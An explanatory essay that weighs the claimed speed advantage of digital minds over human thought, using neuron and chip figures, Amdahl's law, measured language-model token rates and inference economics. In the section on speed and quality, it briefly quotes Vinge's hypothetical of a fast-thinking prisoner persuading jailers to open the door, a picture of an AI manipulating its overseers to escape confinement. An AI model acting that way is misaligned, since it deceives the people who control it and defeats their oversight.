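# The speed advantage of digital computation over human thought in simulation, protein folding and data-centre optimisation

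## Why a digital mind might be faster than a human one

The speed advantage of digital computation is the lead that a general AI would supposedly have over people because electronic circuits work much faster than nerve cells. A general AI is one that can do most intellectual tasks a person can. Many writers infer that such a system would also do scientific and industrial work much faster, especially work that already runs on computers. Examples include simulating how a physical system will behave step by step, finding the three-dimensional shape that a chain of amino acids takes up (the protein folding problem), and optimising data centres, the buildings full of servers that run online services and AI systems.

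### Neurons and processors

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known version of this argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints. Neurons (nerve cells) signal by firing brief electrical pulses called spikes. By Bostrom's figures, a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second (200 Hz), while a modern microprocessor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second (2 GHz), ten million times the rate. Spikes travel along nerve fibres at 120 metres a second or less, while processors can exchange signals optically at the speed of light, 300 million metres a second, which is about 2.5 million times as fast.

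Signal speed limits how large a single thinking machine can be. If any two parts must be able to exchange a message and a reply within 10 milliseconds, each leg can take at most five. Nerve signals travelling at 120 metres a second would allow the parts to be up to 60 centimetres apart. Signals travelling at the speed of light would allow 1,500 kilometres, which is why Bostrom compares the largest such electronic system to a dwarf planet. Firing rate limits how many steps a brain can perform in sequence. Bostrom estimates that a brain cannot perform much more than a hundred sequential operations in under a second, and perhaps only a few dozen, so it has to rely on running enormous numbers of neurons at once.

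Both neural figures are round numbers, and measurements shift the two ratios in opposite directions. For *Firing Frequency Maxima of Fast-Spiking Neurons in Human, Monkey, and Mouse Neocortex*, Wang, Ke and colleagues (2016) applied increasing current to 92 fast-spiking human neurons until the spikes began to fail. The cells, from tissue surgically removed from patients, reached 338 Hz on average, with a range from 191 to 641. At 338 Hz the processor's lead falls from ten million times to about six million. The average neuron fires far less often, at 0.1 to 2 spikes a second according to AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans*. That average depends on how often neurons need to signal, so comparing it with a chip's top speed would be unfair.

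Few connections in the brain come near the maximum signal speed of 120 metres a second. Van Blooijs, van den Boom and colleagues stimulated points on the brain surface of 74 epilepsy patients and timed the response elsewhere (*Developmental trajectory of transmission speed in the human brain*, 2023). In adults, signals moved along long-range connections at roughly 3 to 6 metres a second. Romero-Santiago, Yáñez-Ramos and colleagues found the same pattern in 17 people, with a few fast connections among many slow ones (*White matter conduction in the human brain is mostly slow*, 2026). In the example above, a signal moving at 6 metres a second would cover 3 centimetres instead of 60. Light travels 50 million times faster than that signal.

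The processor figure is still nearly current. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced* lists a peak clock rate of 1.98 GHz for the H100, a widely used AI chip. The several-million-fold difference in speed between the components is therefore about as well established as anything in this subject.

### Latency and throughput

How much the speed gap matters depends on whether a task needs low latency or high throughput. Latency is the time from the start of an operation to its result. Throughput is the amount of work finished per unit of time, including work done in parallel. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Performance Measures* (2017), from a course on computer design, uses laundry as an example. A washer takes 30 minutes and a dryer takes 60. Finishing each load before starting the next gives a latency of 90 minutes and a throughput of one load every 90 minutes.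 Washing the second load while the first dries raises throughput to one load an hour, but latency rises to 120 minutes because washed clothes have to wait for the dryer. Adding a second dryer raises throughput to one load every 30 minutes and brings latency back to 90 minutes.

Washing and drying the same shirt is serial work, because drying must wait for washing to finish. Separate loads are parallel work, because different machines can do them at the same time. Extra machines help only with parallel work. A thousand dryers will not dry one shirt any sooner than a single dryer would, but a faster dryer will. Speedup is the old time for a task divided by the new time, so a dryer that takes 20 minutes instead of 60 gives a speedup of three.

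Bostrom's ratio of ten million compares latencies, or how soon one component can act again. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, compared brains and computers by throughput instead. He multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal to get about 10^17 operations a second for the whole brain. An alternative estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec, scaled up from the retina, was 10^14. A single 2 GHz processor that completes one operation per cycle performs 2 × 10^9. By these estimates, the whole brain performs between 50,000 and 50 million times as many operations a second as a processor that is ten million times faster than a neuron. Computers close that gap by adding processors. In 2014 Bostrom still thought that the brain's total power compared favourably with theirs, though the top supercomputers had come within the range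 of plausible estimates. Computers have a clear speed advantage in long chains of dependent steps.

### The argument in four premises

The inference from fast components to better science and industry has several links, and writers often take them all in one stride. Laid out separately, they are:

1. Digital components are far faster than neurons.
2. So a digital mind would think far faster than a human one.
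3. Faster thinking, together with instant access to information, gives more results or better ones.
4. What holds back simulation, protein folding and data-centre optimisation is the sort of thing that speed improves.

If all four are true, a general AI would have a large edge over people in those three kinds of work.

Premise 1 would be false if spikes were the wrong unit, for instance if much faster processes inside each neuron did most of the brain's computing. Bostrom considered a similar possibility in 1998 and judged that a brain model with time steps of about a millisecond would capture the timing that matters, except for a few special functions such as locating sounds. A millisecond step corresponds to 1,000 Hz, and a 2 GHz processor is still two million times faster.

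Premise 2 is easier to challenge. It would be false if a thought took so many more sequential steps on a chip than in a brain that the chip lost its speed advantage. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would be extremely dangerous, allow for extra steps in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suppose that transistors must switch 1,000 times in a row to do the work of one spike. Transistors switch billions of times a second and fast neurons, by their figure, fire about a hundred times, so a digital mind would still think 10,000 times faster. The 1,000 switches cover only the information that a spike passes on, not the computation by which a neuron "decides" whether to fire. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no agreed figure for that computation, but they would be surprised if it needed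 well over 1,000 switches in series. Adding another 1,000 would halve the speed advantage to 5,000 times. The advantage would disappear only if the chain were some ten million switches long.

This argument is about what physics permits with circuits designed for the purpose, and Yudkowsky and Soares present it that way. It is much weaker as a description of existing machines. Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, points out that an AI chip needs thousands of clock cycles for each of the hundreds of matrix multiplications that a language model performs in sequence. Premise 2 could therefore be true of some possible digital mind but false, or true by a far smaller factor, of the systems that people build.

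Premise 3 has some support even when the difference in speed is small. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, notes that a mind only 10% faster than an equally skilled rival gains more than a month of extra thinking every year. Bostrom cites estimates that people can hold four or five items in working memory at once and store about a billion bits over the long term, a couple of orders of magnitude less than a cheap smartphone. A digital mind could store more information and retrieve it faster. The premise would fail for problems that more thinking of the same quality cannot solve, such as those requiring an idea that the thinker could not form at any speed. It would also fail where nobody has recorded the information needed.

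Premise 4 can be true of one field and false of another. It would be false of protein folding if the field lacked measurements rather than computing time, and false of simulation if the computation needed for an accurate answer grew faster than any likely gain in speed. In a data centre, the obstacle might be a pump that takes minutes to respond.

### Amdahl's law

Even where speed does help, it seldom helps with the whole of a job. If a share p of a task becomes s times faster and the rest stays as it was, the speedup of the whole is

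speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

This is Amdahl's law, and the laundry example shows why it holds. Drying takes 60 of the 90 minutes, so p is two thirds. The faster dryer cuts that to 20 minutes, so s is three. Washing still takes 30 minutes, so the load now takes 50. Drying three times as fast therefore makes the whole load only 1.8 times as fast (90 divided by 50).

Suppose a ten-hour project consists of five hours of thinking and five hours of waiting for a laboratory instrument. A mind that thinks a million times faster finishes the thinking in about 0.018 seconds, but the instrument still takes five hours, so the project as a whole is only 1.999998 times faster. Similarly, making three quarters of a job infinitely fast makes the whole job at most four times faster (Hill and Marty, 2017, *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*).

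| Share of the job made faster | Whole job, if that share is 10 times faster | Whole job, if it is 10,000 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 75% | 3.1 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 99 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 909 | 1,000 |

If half of a job is thinking, it makes almost no difference whether an AI thinks ten times or ten thousand times faster than a person. The dispute over premise 2 matters a great deal only for jobs that are nearly all thinking.

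In the 1960s, many engineers wanted to build faster machines by joining many processors together. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued that this approach had a limit (Amdahl, 1967). He wrote that about 40% of the instructions in ordinary computing went on "housekeeping", or moving and arranging data, and that this work seemed to be serial. He thought engineers might halve it in a machine built for one purpose but were very unlikely to cut it to a third, so extra processors could raise throughput five to seven times at most.

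The industry turned to parallel processing for lack of alternatives when single processors stopped improving at their old pace in the mid-2000s. Hill and Marty calculate that by 2017 each processor was about 20 times slower than it would have been if its performance had kept doubling every 18 months from 2003. AI chips continue the pattern. Between Nvidia's A100 and its successor, the H100, the peak clock rate rose by about 40%, while the number of basic arithmetic units rose from 6,912 to 16,896. More computing power therefore does not automatically make a digital mind think faster.

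Extra processors can also make it practical to tackle a bigger problem. Sotala cites a reply to Amdahl by the computer scientist John Gustafson, who observed that people with larger machines tend to take on larger tasks, and that the added work is mostly parallel. Suppose a calculation has one hour of serial work and nine hours of parallel work. Nine processors finish it in two hours, and no number of processors can finish it in less than one. But ninety processors can do a version with ten times as much parallel work in the same two hours, perhaps by running a simulation in much finer detail. Sotala suggests that a digital mind might similarly use extra parallel hardware to follow more lines of thought at once or weigh more considerations in a decision.

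### Three things that people call speed

Premise 2 concerns how long an AI takes to get from a question to a conclusion when each thought depends on the one before. Bostrom uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a mind that can do all that a human mind can do, but much faster.

The speed at which ordinary programs calculate is different from the speed at which a digital mind would think. In Erdil's 2024 figures, computers multiplied whole numbers at least ten billion times faster than people, while language models wrote text about twenty times faster. Yudkowsky and Soares end their case for fast digital thought with the usefulness of pocket calculators, which is evidence about arithmetic. A general AI could use a calculator or a simulation program, but so can an engineer, and the program would run equally fast for both.

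Many copies of an AI can also run at once. A person needs two decades or more of upbringing before doing skilled work, whereas copying a digital mind takes only the hardware to run it on. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, an essay by the analyst Holden Karnofsky, estimated before the current generation of systems that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. This assumes that training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. Copies increase the total amount of work done, but they shorten a task only as far as its parts can be done in parallel. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, gives the example of searching the internet for a single fact. One person working at ten times the normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while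 ten people searching at the normal speed find it only a little sooner than one would.

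## How fast AI systems think compared with people

Premise 2, the step from fast components to fast thought, needs a measure of thinking speed for both people and machines. Nobody can time a thought directly, so researchers time its outputs, which are choices and actions for people and text for language models.

### Human behaviour at ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, so 10 bits can specify one of 1,024 possibilities. In an interview with The Transmitter (*Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*), Meister illustrates the figure with a typist, who could produce any one of about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second.

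An advanced typist copying a manuscript produces an estimated 10 bits of information per second. Typing 120 words a minute, at five characters per word, takes ten keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each character adds only about one bit on average, compared with the five or six bits that a choice among dozens of keys could carry. Typists evidently depend on this predictability, because they slow down sharply when typing random letters. The estimate ignores how hard the typist strikes each key, since that doesn't affect the text.

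Slow fingers could explain the figure of 10 bits per second, so Zheng and Meister also looked at feats that need little movement. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it from memory. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, and one record holder memorised the scrambled one in 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. The record for memorising binary digits is about 5 bits per second, and the record for a shuffled pack of cards is about 18. Some everyday activities are faster, with reading English at 28 to 45 bits per second and speech at 39, measured across 17 languages. The figure of 10 is therefore accurate only to within a factor of about five.

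Human behaviour conveys about 10 bits per second, but the senses take in far more. One cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the 6 million cones in one eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion, more than 100 million times the rate of behaviour. Even a single neuron in the cortex, firing a few times a second, transmits about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person. Zheng and Meister attribute much of the gap to the difference between parallel and serial processing. The eye processes all parts of an image at once, while people follow one train of thought at a time, and even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one after another. Why the brain works this way remains unexplained.

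A perfect copy of a brain would think faster in proportion to the speed of its hardware. But if one neuron can carry as much information as a person's entire behaviour, slow neurons alone do not explain slow thought, and the speed of a differently organised mind does not follow from the speed of its parts.

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (Zimmer, 2024) that the estimate of 10 bits per second omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. Paradromics, which makes brain implants and so has an interest in the question, calculates that posture alone takes about 465 bits per second, based on describing 14 groups of joints, each with ten possible positions, ten times a second. Sauerbrei still found the case for the estimate "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories, which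 are what matter for scientific work.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains why the two kinds of figure can both be right. Someone turning a Rubik's cube makes a few high-level decisions a second, such as which face to turn. Practised movements, the spinal cord and the sense of touch then fill in the detail of each turn, which is not included in the 10 bits. Jiang also points out that every measurement so far comes from behaviour, so a faster inner stream of plans or ideas remains possible. Zheng and Meister think the feeling of having such a stream is an illusion, but nobody has measured the stream itself.

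### From clock cycles to tokens

Language models are the closest thing to a general AI whose speed can be measured. They produce text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. To produce each token, the model passes numbers through a series of layers, each of which multiplies them by large tables of stored values called matrices. Each token depends on the one before it, so the model generates them in sequence.

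*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* traces how delays add up from a single clock cycle to a whole token. Nvidia's A100 chip runs at up to 1.41 GHz, so a cycle lasts about 0.7 billionths of a second, but no useful step of the model's work finishes in one cycle. Fetching a number from the nearest on-chip memory takes about 30 cycles, and from the next level of memory 200 to 350. With other overheads, any matrix multiplication takes at least 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 cycles. One big enough to keep most of the chip busy takes about 100 microseconds.

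A large model of the time had around 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that had to happen in order. Two hundred multiplications at 100 microseconds each take 20 milliseconds, so the model could produce 50 tokens a second, with each token taking about 28 million clock cycles. A neuron can fire four times in 20 milliseconds at 200 times a second, the maximum Bostrom gives.

The model takes 20 milliseconds per token partly because operators choose to use their chips efficiently. If every multiplication took only the minimum 4.5 microseconds, 200 of them would take 0.9 milliseconds, and the model would write about 1,100 tokens a second. To make each multiplication that small, operators would have to spread the model over many chips, which would then be idle most of the time. They prefer to process many users' requests together in the same 20 milliseconds, which raises throughput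 but doesn't make any one answer arrive sooner.

Erdil concluded that there was "no meaningful sense" in which the models of 2024 thought faster than people. The figures don't support so strong a claim, since 50 tokens a second is about 15 times the speed of ordinary speech. Erdil also estimated that a brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, enough to run one of those models at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. But that is an estimate of total capacity, and people do not produce thousands of words a second. The argument is a sound objection to the ratio of ten million, which compares a clock cycle with a spike, because neither is a unit of thought.

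### What sets the speed of a language model

If adding chips makes each multiplication smaller, it is natural to ask why companies do not simply add chips until their models are thousands of times faster. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, answers with a mathematical model of the time each token takes. It has four components:

- arithmetic, the time the chips spend adding and multiplying;
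- memory, the time they take to read the model's parameters (its stored values) into the parts of the chip that calculate;
- network transfer, the time the data take to pass between chips, which depends on the amount of data;
- latency, the fixed delay of starting each operation or exchange, however little data it involves.

Some of these overlap, so the total is less than the sum of the four. For instance, a chip can calculate while it reads the next parameters.

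For one chip working alone, memory is usually the bottleneck. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each fills 140 gigabytes, and the chip has to read all of it for every token. An H100 reads about 3.3 terabytes a second, so even if the model fitted on one chip, each token would take 42 milliseconds. Splitting the model over N chips divides the reading among them. But the chips then have to combine their partial results after every multiplication, and the more chips there are, the longer each exchange takes. In a simplified version that ignores limits on network transfer, the time per token is

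time = 2·L·r·t·(√N − 1) + M/(N·B)

where L is the number of layers, r the number of exchanges per layer, t the delay for one message between chips, M the size of the parameters and B the rate at which each chip reads memory. The first part grows as chips are added and the second shrinks. For a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers, four exchanges per layer and a delay of one microsecond per message, the formula gives these results:

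| Number of chips | Waiting for exchanges | Reading memory | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 42.4 ms | about 24 |
| 8 | 1.2 ms | 5.3 ms | about 155 |
| 26 | 2.6 ms | 1.6 ms | about 235 |
| 104 | 5.9 ms | 0.4 ms | about 160 |

The model runs fastest on 26 chips, and adding more slows it down, regardless of budget. According to Epoch AI's own summary, *Inference Economics of Language Models*, operators could quadruple a model's speed each time they doubled the cost per token, indefinitely, if there were no delays in exchanging data between chips. With those delays, network latency matters more than memory speed. For large models, halving the delay per message cuts the minimum time per token by about 37%, while doubling memory speed cuts it by about 21%.

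Larger models are slower because they have more parameters to read and more layers to run one after another. Speed falls roughly with the square root of the number of parameters, so a model 100 times larger writes about a tenth as fast. Measurements on Google's PaLM models fit this rule well. The versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters took 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token at their fastest. This slowdown matters for a general AI, which may need to be very large. On H100 chips, the simplified formula allows 966 tokens a second for a model with 8 billion parameters, but only 56 for GPT-4, based on outsiders' descriptions of its design.

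Engineers can get round parts of the limit. In speculative decoding, the system guesses several tokens ahead using a method that takes little computation, often a small model, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. Epoch AI finds that this can double the speed at no extra cost. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only a fraction of the parameters, so the chips have less to read and calculate. Diffusion models start from a blank or scrambled passage and refine many tokens at once over a series of passes, instead of producing them in strict order. Google's DiffusionGemma wrote 2,409 tokens in 4.4 seconds, or about 550 a second, in a test recorded in Willison's *16 posts tagged “llm-performance”* (2026).

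Operators also have little reason to generate text faster than their customers can read, so a chatbot's usual speed depends on its users as well as its hardware. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) reports that interactive services typically aim for 50 to 100 milliseconds per token, or 10 to 20 tokens a second. A 7-billion-parameter model on a single A100 could deliver about 145 tokens a second to one user. The same chip could in theory produce on the order of 10,000 tokens a second in total by combining many requests.

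### Measured speeds

Demand changed when models began to reason at length and to work as agents, carrying out long chains of steps with nobody reading along. Chip makers responded with hardware designed for low latency. VentureBeat (2026) reported that in May 2026 the chip company Cerebras ran Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, at 981 tokens a second. That was 6.7 times the speed of the fastest provider using ordinary AI chips and 23 times the median (therefore about 43 tokens a second).

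Cerebras achieves this by reducing the delays in Erdil's model. Its chip is a whole silicon wafer, about the size of a dinner plate, with 44 gigabytes of memory alongside the processors. The processors can read parameters far faster than they could from separate memory chips, and most data exchanges between them stay on the wafer. Kimi K2.6 also uses only 32 billion of its parameters for any one token, because it is a mixture-of-experts model.

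A conversational speaker produces about 150 words a minute. At three quarters of a word per token, the fastest provider's 981 tokens a second is about 44,000 words a minute, roughly 300 times the speed of speech. The median provider's 43 tokens a second is about 1,900 words a minute, or 13 times the speed of speech. The clock-rate comparison suggested a ratio of ten million, which is about 34,000 times too high for the fastest provider and nearly 800,000 times too high for the median. Zheng and Meister's measure gives similar ratios to the speech comparison. At five characters per word and one bit per character, the fastest provider produces about 3,700 bits a second and the median about 160, compared with 10 for a typist. Zheng and Meister look ahead to machines with cognition at kilobits per second, a rate the fastest language models already reach by this measure.

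Speeds rose further over the summer of 2026. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026) announced that Cerebras hardware ran OpenAI's frontier model GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, 11 times the speed of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which implies about 68 tokens a second for Fable. A few days later, Cerebras (2026) introduced a new machine that runs a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-120B, at more than 4,400 tokens a second. At the Hot Chips conference that month, Nvidia presented a rack of chips based on technology from the start-up Groq, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis timed the rack at 3,431 tokens a second on the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, and Nvidia's own demonstration reached 10,996.

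The fastest system is a chip that can run only one model. *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* (Willison, 2026) reports that the Canadian start-up Taalas built an 8-billion-parameter model directly into silicon in February 2026.

| Model and hardware | Tokens per second | Multiple of speech at 150 words a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, median provider | 43 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras | 750 | 225 |
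| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras | 981 | about 300 |
| Gemma 4 31B on Nvidia's Groq rack, Artificial Analysis test | 3,431 | about 1,000 |
| GPT-OSS-120B on Cerebras | 4,400 | about 1,300 |
| Gemma 4 31B on Nvidia's Groq rack, Nvidia demonstration | 10,996 | about 3,300 |
| Llama 3.1 8B on Taalas | 17,000 | about 5,100 |

The rows in the table are not strictly comparable. For example, Artificial Analysis sent the Groq rack one request at a time, which gives the highest speed per user that the hardware can produce, whereas the rival services in that test were also handling other customers. Even so, the table shows clearly enough that multiples in the thousands come from small models, while the largest and most capable models reach a few hundred at best. In *Efficient LLM Inference*, Kozyrakis (2025) predicted from a study of hardware limits at Nvidia that hardware could easily exceed 2,000 tokens a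 second for each user, but that passing 10,000 would take smaller models, shorter inputs or better algorithms. Both results above 10,000 in the table come from small models.

### Why tokens per second is an imperfect measure of thought

Expressing an AI system's speed as a multiple of human speech compares their outputs, and the amount of thinking behind each can vary greatly. A person may talk for a minute without much thought, or think for a minute before saying yes. Speech understates human thinking speed if Jiang's faster inner stream exists, and overstates it if people usually need longer to work out an idea than to say it.

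The amount of computation per word differs too. A model that performs 200 matrix multiplications in order for each token, at 50 tokens a second, completes 10,000 sequential steps a second. Bostrom estimated that the brain completes not much more than a hundred. Counted in sequential steps, even the ordinary model of 2024 was up to 100 times faster than a person, rather than 15 times. The choice of unit alone can therefore change the answer by a factor of ten, and nobody knows how many matrix multiplications are equivalent to a round of neural firing, which is a very different operation.

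Models also differ in how many tokens they need. Many now write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and these tokens take as long to produce as any others. A model that needs four times as many tokens as another has to produce them four times as fast to finish at the same time. Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a set of nine tests, in November 2026. O’Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, notes that it produced 275 million tokens on these tests, almost four times as many as the median model. It took more than four minutes to begin an answer and 45 minutes to complete the average task.

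Time to a finished answer is often a better measure of speed. In the May 2026 test of Kimi K2.6, which used a 10,000-token request and called for 500 tokens of output, the Cerebras system finished in 5.6 seconds and the developer's own service in 163.7. Writing 500 tokens at 981 a second takes only half a second, so the Cerebras system spent about nine tenths of its time reading the request and reasoning about it. Epoch AI gives 10 tokens a second as the old yardstick for human reading speed. At that rate, a person would need almost 17 minutes just to read the request, and would have read fewer than 60 tokens when the Cerebras system finished and less than a fifth of the request when the developer's service did.

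Tokens per second also measures only one stream of text, and companies increasingly run many at once. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an experiment in which Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 subagents (copies working on parts of the job) to write a prototype operating system. They worked around the clock for eight days, and the system started up on a laptop with working windows, file storage and network access. Most of the speed came from parallel work, which a single copy's tokens per second doesn't measure.

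### What physics permits and what people can afford

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a digital mind could think 10,000 times faster than a person, but the machine they describe is very different from today's language models. On the *If Anyone Builds It* website, they describe transistors that record which neurons are firing, connected to hard-wired circuits that compute which will fire next. They acknowledge that a version in which each neuron is either on or off would probably be too crude to do what a brain does, and that hard-wired rules could not learn. They allow 1,000 switches per spike to account for a richer signal, whose strength changes through 999 interactions along the way. The delays Erdil describes come from fetching parameters from memory and passing results between general-purpose chips. A machine with a dedicated circuit for each connection would avoid most of these delays.

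In a discussion below Erdil's 2024 post, an engineer who works on AI chips estimated that a machine with a separate multiplying circuit for every parameter of a 175-billion-parameter model could run one to two million times faster than a brain. It would need about 310,000 times the silicon of one H100. The human brain has about 10^14 connections, by Zheng and Meister's count, and giving each one its own circuit would take the silicon of nearly 180 million H100s. A reply in the discussion considered an even larger machine. As a single chip, it would cover about two square kilometres, and because light takes time to cross that distance, its parts could synchronise only about 300,000 times a second. The engineer answered that designers would use thousands of separate chips with optical links instead. Even 300,000 steps a second is 1,500 times a neuron's 200. Physics therefore allows a very large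 speed advantage, but the figure of a million or more depends on a machine that nobody has tried to build because, according to the engineer, slower systems that share their hardware earn more from the same silicon and electricity.

The Taalas chip is a small step towards dedicated circuits. It runs its model about 17 times faster than Erdil's formula allows for a model of that size on H100s. To reach this speed, the company stored each parameter in three or six bits, which reduces precision. The model was already a year and a half old when the chip appeared, and the chip's owner cannot load a better model onto it.

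Gwern's *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* lists other speedups that developers had not yet exploited in 2025. Some reduce the number of steps. Programming languages designed for AI could express a program in far fewer tokens, and a model could reason in compressed internal numbers instead of words. It could also stop early on easy tokens, or start several short lines of reasoning in parallel and keep the best. Other speedups make each step quicker. Developers could merge layers or remove slow ones, run chips at higher clock speeds with stronger cooling, and retrain a model into a single network of logic gates with no separate layers. Light-based hardware might eventually replace electronic circuits.

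Gwern starts with a programming task that a Cerebras system completed in 1,500 milliseconds, writing 1,500 tokens a second. Gwern would not be surprised if all the savings combined cut the time to about 10 milliseconds. The system already writes at 450 times the speed of speech, and this further 150-fold gain would bring it to well over 10,000 times. This is an informed guess, and the savings may not multiply so neatly, since several of them shrink the model and might make its answers worse. Gwern also doubts that anyone would need complicated programs within milliseconds. The speed would matter more in direct competition, such as financial trading, where being slightly faster than a rival can win most of the trades.

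For now, limited memory and cost keep most users near the bottom of the speed range. Each chip in Nvidia's Groq rack has about 500 megabytes of memory, while one of Nvidia's newest general-purpose AI chips has 288 gigabytes, about 576 times as much. A 31-billion-parameter model needs about 62 of the Groq chips, and a large mixture-of-experts model needs more than a thousand. Cerebras used about 20 of its systems to run Kimi K2.6 and offered it only to large businesses. A Cerebras director told VentureBeat that the company's prices were generally in the middle to upper part of the range for ordinary chips, but that it could not serve six other large models at the same time.

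Faster service for the leading models has become cheaper. Willison recorded that in February 2026 Anthropic charged six times the normal price to run Claude Opus 4.6 at 2.5 times the normal speed. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that by November Anthropic charged twice the normal price to run Fable 5.2 at up to 2.5 times the normal speed.

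## Whether faster thinking is better thinking

A mind that thinks 300 times faster has 300 times as many thoughts in a day, but Premise 3 is true only if the extra thoughts lead to results that a slower thinker would have missed.

### Speed and quality

Bostrom distinguishes speed superintelligence from quality superintelligence, which he describes as a mind at least as fast as a human one and vastly better in the quality of its thinking. He compares this difference in quality to the gap between people and other animals, or between people with and without some mental ability. He also describes collective superintelligence, in which many smaller minds work together, mostly on tasks that can be split into parts.

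These forms differ in what Bostrom calls "direct reach", the tasks a mind can do as it is. "Indirect reach" adds whatever it could do by first creating another kind of mind. *Superintelligence 5* summarises the argument that each form could eventually lead to the others, so their indirect reach is the same. A fast mind might spend centuries of its own time designing a smarter one, but this works only if it is able to design one at all.

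In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge doubted that speed alone would be enough. He called fast thinking "weak superhumanity" and granted that it could be formidable. A prisoner who thought a million times faster than the jailers, he argued, would surely talk them into opening the door. "Strong superhumanity" would be more than a human-like mind running faster. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, sped up until it had lived through a thousand years, would ever arrive at a single idea of the kind people have. He clearly expected the answer to be no, though he allowed that a dog's mind cleverly rewired and then sped up might be different.

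One reply comes from the theory of computation. A problem is computable if some finite list of instructions solves it in a finite number of steps. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that one simple machine can carry out any such list, given enough time and memory. A person with a pencil, unlimited paper and enough time can do the same. If a smarter mind is itself a computation, a person could therefore work through its reasoning step by step and reach its conclusions, perhaps without understanding them. A dog can't follow written instructions at any speed. On this view, people have crossed a threshold that dogs have not, and beyond it enough time can make up for lower-quality thinking.

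But somebody has to write the instructions. The one method that needs no insight is exhaustive search, such as trying every string of symbols until one is a valid proof. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10^1,699 strings of 1,000 characters. Each further character multiplies the number by 50, so a mind ten million times faster could search strings only about four characters longer in the same time. A better mathematician succeeds by knowing which strings to ignore. The reply to Vinge is right about what is possible in principle, but in practice a fast mind gains very little unless it also has good judgement about where to look.

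The history of science offers rough evidence on whether more thinking produces proportionally more discoveries. In the discussion below the *Superintelligence 5* notes, one commenter reported counting the advances in four lists of significant discoveries and finding that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. Others replied that the easy discoveries are made first, and one physicist said that each publishable experiment on graphene had been far harder than the last. Such lists may also include only a limited number of discoveries per decade, which would by itself produce much of the decline. These figures reflect adding scientists rather than speeding them up, but they are no reason to expect a thousand times as much thought to yield a thousand times as many discoveries.

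### Many attempts and a checker

A fast system can use its extra time to reason at greater length, working out intermediate steps and going back to fix mistakes it detects. It can also attempt the problem many times from scratch, provided that a program or person able to tell right answers from wrong ones picks out the best attempt.

The arithmetic of repeated attempts is simple. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, then all n attempts fail with probability (1−q)^n. The probability that at least one succeeds is

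1 − (1 − q)^n

With a 1% chance per attempt, 100 attempts all fail 37% of the time, so they succeed 63% of the time.

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
| 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Speed increases the number of attempts but doesn't change the chance that each one succeeds. A system that can make 300 attempts in the time of one raises a 1% chance of success to 95%, but a 0.01% chance to only 3%. Vinge's example of a dog's mind run at high speed belongs with the low-probability cases.

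The formula holds only if the attempts are independent, and a model's attempts often fail for the same reason. Suppose a model averages one success per 100 attempts over a set of 100 problems. If it has a 1% chance on each problem, 100 attempts at each will solve about 63 of them. If it instead solves one problem every time and the rest never, the extra attempts won't solve any more problems.

Without a checker, one of the attempts may be right, but nobody can tell which. Choosing at random succeeds with probability q, the same as making a single attempt. Even a slightly unreliable checker passes a large share of wrong answers when right answers are rare. If 1% of attempts are correct and the checker passes all of those along with 1% of the wrong ones, about half of the answers it passes are wrong. That share rises to about five sixths if it passes 5% of the wrong ones.

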